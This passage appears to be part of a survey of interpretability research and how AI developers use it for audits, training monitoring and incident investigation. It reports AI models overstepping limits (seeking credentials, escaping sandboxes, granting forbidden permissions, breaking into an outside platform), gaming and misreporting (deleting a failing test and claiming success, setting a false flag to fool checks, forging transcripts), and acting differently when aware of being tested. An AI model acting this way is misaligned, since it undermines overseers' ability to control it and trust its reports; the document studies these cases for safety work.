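Only the last explanation fits the results of all four tests. Lindsey and colleagues used this approach when they replaced Texas features with California ones, which is why their experiment was more convincing than switching features off. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the rival explanations, and backup routes may operate only on some inputs.

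The paper therefore recommends testing findings against explicit alternatives. Scrambling one block of layers tests whether the finding depends on what that block learned. Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe could find a pattern even in random labels. If several explanations remain after these tests, researchers should report them all. Many of these controls take little compute, and 20 random versions are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05.

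Some interpretability researchers prefer to judge a method by its usefulness. In an auditing game, for example, a tool is useful if it helps auditors win, even if its readings are partly wrong. The paper accepts this standard but points out that a test of usefulness without a control can also produce false findings. It does not require controls for exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses. An auditor can therefore use an NLA to find leads without controls, but needs them before presenting a reading as a diagnosis.

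### A computer chip under the same methods

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much scientists can learn about a system when they can record everything, repeat an experiment exactly, and change any part. Researchers have the same access to neural networks, and the usual reply to comparisons with neuroscience is that this makes networks much easier to study than brains. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Engineers understand this chip completely, so the methods' answers were easy to check.

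The simulation recorded the state of all 3,510 transistors while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game, so a careless scientist might conclude that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong.

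No transistor is specific to one game. The transistors are parts of simple devices, such as circuits that add numbers, and a game fails when a transistor it needs is disabled. Explaining the failures by game-specific transistors was therefore wrong, even though the data were perfect and the effects were real. An analysis of the wiring was also misleading, because it sorted the transistors into several types although the chip has only one physical type.

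Jonas and Kording think the experiment would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat one operation, such as a single sum, instead of playing a whole game. Researchers can do this with language models by changing one word in a prompt or comparing thousands of prompts that differ in only one respect.

### The false findings that full access removes

Exact recording removes errors caused by noisy instruments, and running more inputs removes errors caused by small samples. Full access also makes the controls possible, because a researcher can scramble a network's weights in seconds, which nobody can do with the connections in a brain.

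With full access, though, researchers make at least as many comparisons, and usually more. They can still mistake information in the prompt for something the model worked out, choose one of several explanations that fit, or name a part after the task they happened to test. Interventions and controls can expose each of these mistakes, but only if researchers think of the right ones.

A random network is also the wrong control for some questions. It can show that a probe's reading doesn't depend on training, but not how often the probe would wrongly flag a sound, fully trained model as deceptive. To measure that, researchers need a model that has had the same training apart from the fault. AI developers can make such pairs whenever they plant a fault. If an auditor examined both models without knowing which one had the fault, the audit would test both whether the auditor can find the fault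 and whether they report one in the sound model.

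## What developers have used before release and after incidents

Anthropic seems to have published more than any other developer about inspecting the internal states of its models before release. Most of this is in system cards, the long safety reports that accompany new models. The results of these inspections are harder to check than those of an auditing game, because nobody knows in advance what the inspections should find.

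### Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in its audit. One of their findings led to the discovery of faulty training examples that had caused the model to reply in the wrong language. Anthropic inspected its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, more extensively, and offered it only to selected organizations for defensive work on computer security. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model describes using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), directions for emotions and personality traits, steering, and a verbalizer like those in NLAs.

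Anthropic also used the SAE to monitor training. Researchers picked features for worrying subjects, including deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). They regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged those in which one of these features had a peak activation in the top 1 percent for a comparison set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed the uninteresting ones, such as fiction about deceitful characters. People then read the most worrying of the rest.

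This procedure finds leads, but its error rate is unknown. Each feature will flag about 1 percent of ordinary transcripts even if nothing is wrong, so false alarms add up across features, as they do across a panel of probes. Anthropic also doesn't say how many transcripts it sampled.

Some of the leads were good. In one training task, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. While it planned this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. The solution was valid, so a scorer that checked only the result would have rewarded it. Anthropic was concerned that such rewards could teach a model to ignore restrictions it internally represents as moral.

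Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems that this monitoring had exposed but, as Amodei recommended, never trained the model on the feature readings themselves. Internal inspection has therefore changed how a model was trained, though it doesn't appear to have determined whether one was released. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which ordinary tests had already shown.

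### What the readings added to the transcripts

Researchers also examined episodes in which early versions of Mythos Preview misbehaved, either during training or while helping Anthropic's staff with code.

| What the model did | What the transcript showed | What the internal readings added |
|---|---|---|
| Searched a running program's memory for login credentials | The search itself | Signs that it represented the search as risky, but no clear sign that it considered it wrong |
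| Planned a way round a safety block | An admission that the block was right | Signs of evasion, but also of a view that the workaround was legitimate |
| Gave itself forbidden permissions with code that then erased itself | The word "sneaky", and an innocent reason for the erasure | A description of the erasure as a way to avoid detection |
| Submitted an answer from records it was not supposed to read | A plan to make its margin of error look believable | No sign of cheating during the search that exposed the answer |
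| Used forbidden macros and set a variable saying it had not | The false variable | A description of the variable as a trick to fool automated checks |

In every case, the transcript alone showed that something was wrong. The readings helped mainly with establishing intent, which can matter a good deal for deciding what to fix. In the fourth episode, for example, features for cheating became strongly active only after the answer appeared, so Anthropic concluded that the model had come across the answer by accident rather than gone looking for it.

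That conclusion depends on the SAE having the right features, and another episode suggests it may lack some. After breaking a test that used to pass, Mythos Preview deleted the test file and reported success. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10 percent of the tokens, but no SAE feature for graders was active. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. An SAE that was too small could also explain the missing signs of cheating in the fourth episode. But the verbalizer could be wrong, since the instructions for the deleted-file task mentioned a reward for passing tests, and it could easily have made up a grader from that.

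Even an accurately labelled feature can have surprising effects. When researchers suppressed a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in the credentials episode, the model stopped searching and did the task by ordinary means. Amplifying the feature also made the search less common, but because the model refused to continue. A high reading could therefore accompany either a dangerous action or a refusal. Steering the model towards calm or relaxation made destructive actions more common, apparently because the model deliberated less, while steering it towards frustration or paranoia made them less common.

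The readings were less useful for finding where the misbehaviour came from. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness became more common during later training, while concealment and destructive actions became slightly less common. Researchers struggled to trace these changes to particular features, partly because a feature's effect on behaviour often changed as training went on. In some cases, they found the data responsible by searching the training set for key phrases, which requires no access to the model's internals.

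### Suppressing awareness of a test

Developers can't easily stop a capable model from recognizing a test, but they can weaken its internal representation of being tested and see whether it behaves worse. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored a suspiciously low 0 percent for misalignment. After the team subtracted a direction representing evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the score rose to 8 percent.

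For Mythos Preview, Anthropic first estimated how often the model recognized its tests. Researchers removed audit transcripts that openly mentioned testing, then applied the verbalizer to the last token before each reply. The verbalizer indicated awareness of a test in 7.6 percent of the model's turns, usually when the reply didn't mention it, and gave unclear signs in another 9.4 percent. In 465 transcripts of real coding work, it indicated awareness in only 7 of about 2,700 turns. Anthropic acknowledges that false readings may be more common when the stakes are higher, as in audits involving blackmail and uranium sales, so the coding result may understate the rate of false readings in the audits. A separate probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

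In the steering experiment, researchers subtracted three directions, which they computed by comparing activations on matched prompts. The directions represented recognizing a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. As a control, they subtracted directions for irrelevant contrasts, such as a train arriving at a station versus leaving it. They set the strength to a tenth of a typical activation's size because stronger steering began to produce strange output.

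Misbehaviour increased moderately, mostly through helping users who wanted to misuse the model. Deception scores rose a little, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with its awareness suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering.

This is fairly reassuring, although the experiment may have over- or underestimated the effect of awareness. Such mild steering probably leaves some awareness in place, so removing all of it might have revealed more misbehaviour. But a direction for being monitored may also represent general caution, and a less cautious model would comply with more harmful requests even if awareness of tests had never affected its behaviour. The train directions control for the disturbance that any steering causes, but not for a loss of caution.

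### Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are two versions of one model with different safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), both more often express suspicion of being tested than any other recent Claude model does, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

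Anthropic has also changed how it measures a model's unspoken awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the new method, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tools' readings connect awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

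The new figure is much higher than the 7.6 percent for Mythos Preview, but we can't tell from the two whether awareness has increased since April. The older figure counted turns instead of transcripts. If 7.6 percent of turns showed awareness, independently of one another, a transcript with seven turns would have a 42 percent chance of containing at least one such turn. The new measure is also stricter, because it counts awareness only when it influences a choice.

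cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 system card has little or nothing on how this awareness changes behaviour, either in size or direction. This is a fair criticism. A reader who knows that awareness of testing influenced choices in 43 percent of transcripts, but not whether it made them better or worse, can't correct the test results for it. The steering experiments on earlier models at least attempted such a correction.

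Anthropic judged the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations to be low. Its evidence included interpretability research, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing. One of the clearest improvements was in behaviour, which can be measured without reading the model's activations. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 situations where most tasks required escaping from a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. Help Net Security reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of them, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5.

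### OpenAI's probes

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal traffic. Activation probes are the first layer, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. It makes sense to start with the test that needs the least compute, but if the later layers examine only what the probes flag, they can't catch anything the probes miss.

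OpenAI relies on behaviour to measure how well aligned a model is. Its *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes fixed sets of test tasks, observation of models in training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. It also reports a finding that bears on cheema's complaint, that models that often reasoned about the purpose of a test were more likely to respect warnings in real use than in comparable tests. Awareness of a test can evidently accompany worse behaviour in it, so developers can't assume that a model will behave worse in real use than its score suggests.

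### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the message board, Henry writes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026). He searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page account for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them in either. OpenAI said its current monitor of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor wasn't running at the time.

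The transcripts were not entirely trustworthy, because the agents expected a scorer to read them and had extensively researched how to forge, edit or delete them. METR found successful forgeries in about 7 percent of the transcripts it checked. All were minor, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones.

Investigators can often recover activations after an incident by running the same weights on the same text. METR couldn't do this because it couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Even with access to the model, rerunning it on a forged transcript would have produced activations for the altered text, not the original. To keep agents from editing the evidence, a developer would have to record internal readings during the run and store them where the agents can't reach them.

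Henry thinks nobody inspected the model partly because the tools for such a case are immature. Using them would also have taken a lot of compute. If the transcripts averaged 50,000 tokens, an NLA that writes 500 tokens about each activation would have needed to write 32.5 billion tokens to cover a single layer. Investigators would have had to pick a few moments to examine, such as when an agent first joined the attack.

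### Anthropic's incident investigations

Anthropic has had incidents of its own. Its *Alignment* page lists an assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents and an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude in evaluations and internal use. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the interpretability team has put a lot of work into investigating such incidents, including one during cybersecurity testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. These investigations often depend on working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led to the decision.

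A later model, Claude Mythos 5, gave a result similar to the Mythos Preview episodes. It sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and Anthropic reports that its internal analyses indicate the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Better explanations of the rules would help a model that doesn't know it is breaking them, but probably not one that does.

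Incidents have affected Anthropic's overall view of risk more visibly than internal readings have. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still argues that a severe fault affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training these models actually received, and the alignment assessment, of which internal inspection is only one part. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

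### Google DeepMind's turn to practical problems

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up on completely understanding models. Its disappointing results with SAEs had already encouraged this change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team now chooses problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well and on which its skills give it an advantage. The team also judged that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, that of large models acting as agents in complex environments and reasoning at length.

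Nanda insists on concrete tasks for two reasons. Researchers fool themselves very easily, and a task with a measurable result helps them check whether an insight is true. A true insight can still be useless, so the task should also be a proxy for something important, such as keeping future models from thinking they are being tested. The Sonnet 4.5 steering experiment is the kind of work the team has in mind, because it raised a misleading score of zero without anyone having to explain how the model works.

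A task may stop representing the thing it stands for. For example, a team trying to reduce test awareness might find a training method that lowers a probe's readings while the model recognizes tests as easily as before. The team would then appear to be making excellent progress on the task. Researchers can guard against this by occasionally checking their results with a different method, if one exists. Perhaps partly for this reason, Nanda hasn't abandoned research driven by curiosity, which he says can sometimes be extremely powerful.

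### Anthropic's update of December 2026

Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Its main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is focusing on detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalize.

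The reasons for inspecting internal states are more urgent than DeepMind's. Developers currently catch many problems by reading what models write, including their reasoning, but this may be getting harder. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their thinking internally, monitors will have to read activations. The growing number of incidents has also created demand for people who can explain what a model was doing.

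In working with its own tools, the team also found it difficult to get a complete account of a model's mechanisms and easier to translate activations into text. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this translation. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which is sensible given that they often invent details.

### Progress towards the 2027 goal

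When Amodei wrote his essay in April 2025, Anthropic was aiming for interpretability that could reliably detect most model problems by 2027. It has since used interpretability tools to monitor training, applied them to audits and incidents, and put them into production.

There is much less evidence of reliability. To measure progress, Anthropic would need to collect problems it discovered by other means, such as user complaints or incidents, and report how many of them internal inspection would have caught. No such figure appears to be public. The known results suggest that it would be well short of "most", since the SAE and the verbalizer disagreed about one of the clearest episodes in Mythos Preview, and the verbalizer and the probe often disagreed about evaluation awareness. If "by 2027" meant the start of the year, Anthropic has almost certainly missed the goal. If it meant the end, the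 team has about a year left, and some of the work it now plans would not produce results until 2028.

Anthropic isn't bound by the goal, so outsiders can't hold it to a date for a reliable scan. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned safety work. As thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, these plans are fully subject to change, although Anthropic says it will try not to make them less ambitious. The policy also calls for a Risk Report every three to six months, so outsiders can expect regular accounts of how the work is going.

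### The case for still pursuing full explanation

Some researchers think the field is giving up too early on fully explaining models. Practical tools can find a fault, but only a nearly complete explanation could show that a model has none. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* suggests that success would let developers turn down the parts of a model responsible for cheating or deception, and that a nearly perfect "brain scan" could check models for deception while people used them.

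In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that this may be much closer than most of the field believes. He thinks researchers misread the evidence for superposition, and that neurons that seem to pack in arbitrary concepts are mostly extending one central concept to related cases. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main function.

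If he is right, the basic units of large language models are far more readable than researchers had thought, and inspectors may not need SAEs to find a model's concepts. Some OpenAI employees called the work a historic moment, while several interpretability specialists thought it was merely fine. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers it important but warns against comparing the 90 percent with an earlier figure of 1.7 percent, because the two measure different things.

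Inspectors would need more than readable neurons to understand a whole model. A network with a million neurons has two million poles. If 10 percent of them were exceptions, there would be 200,000, and a rare fault could easily involve some of those. Inspectors would also have to work out how the other 1.8 million poles act together, and the labels could fail on unusual inputs, as the BERT neuron's label did.

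Goodfire could test the claim by repeating the audit on a copy of Qwen3-32B with random weights and by running an auditing game in which the auditor sees only the neurons' labels and connections.
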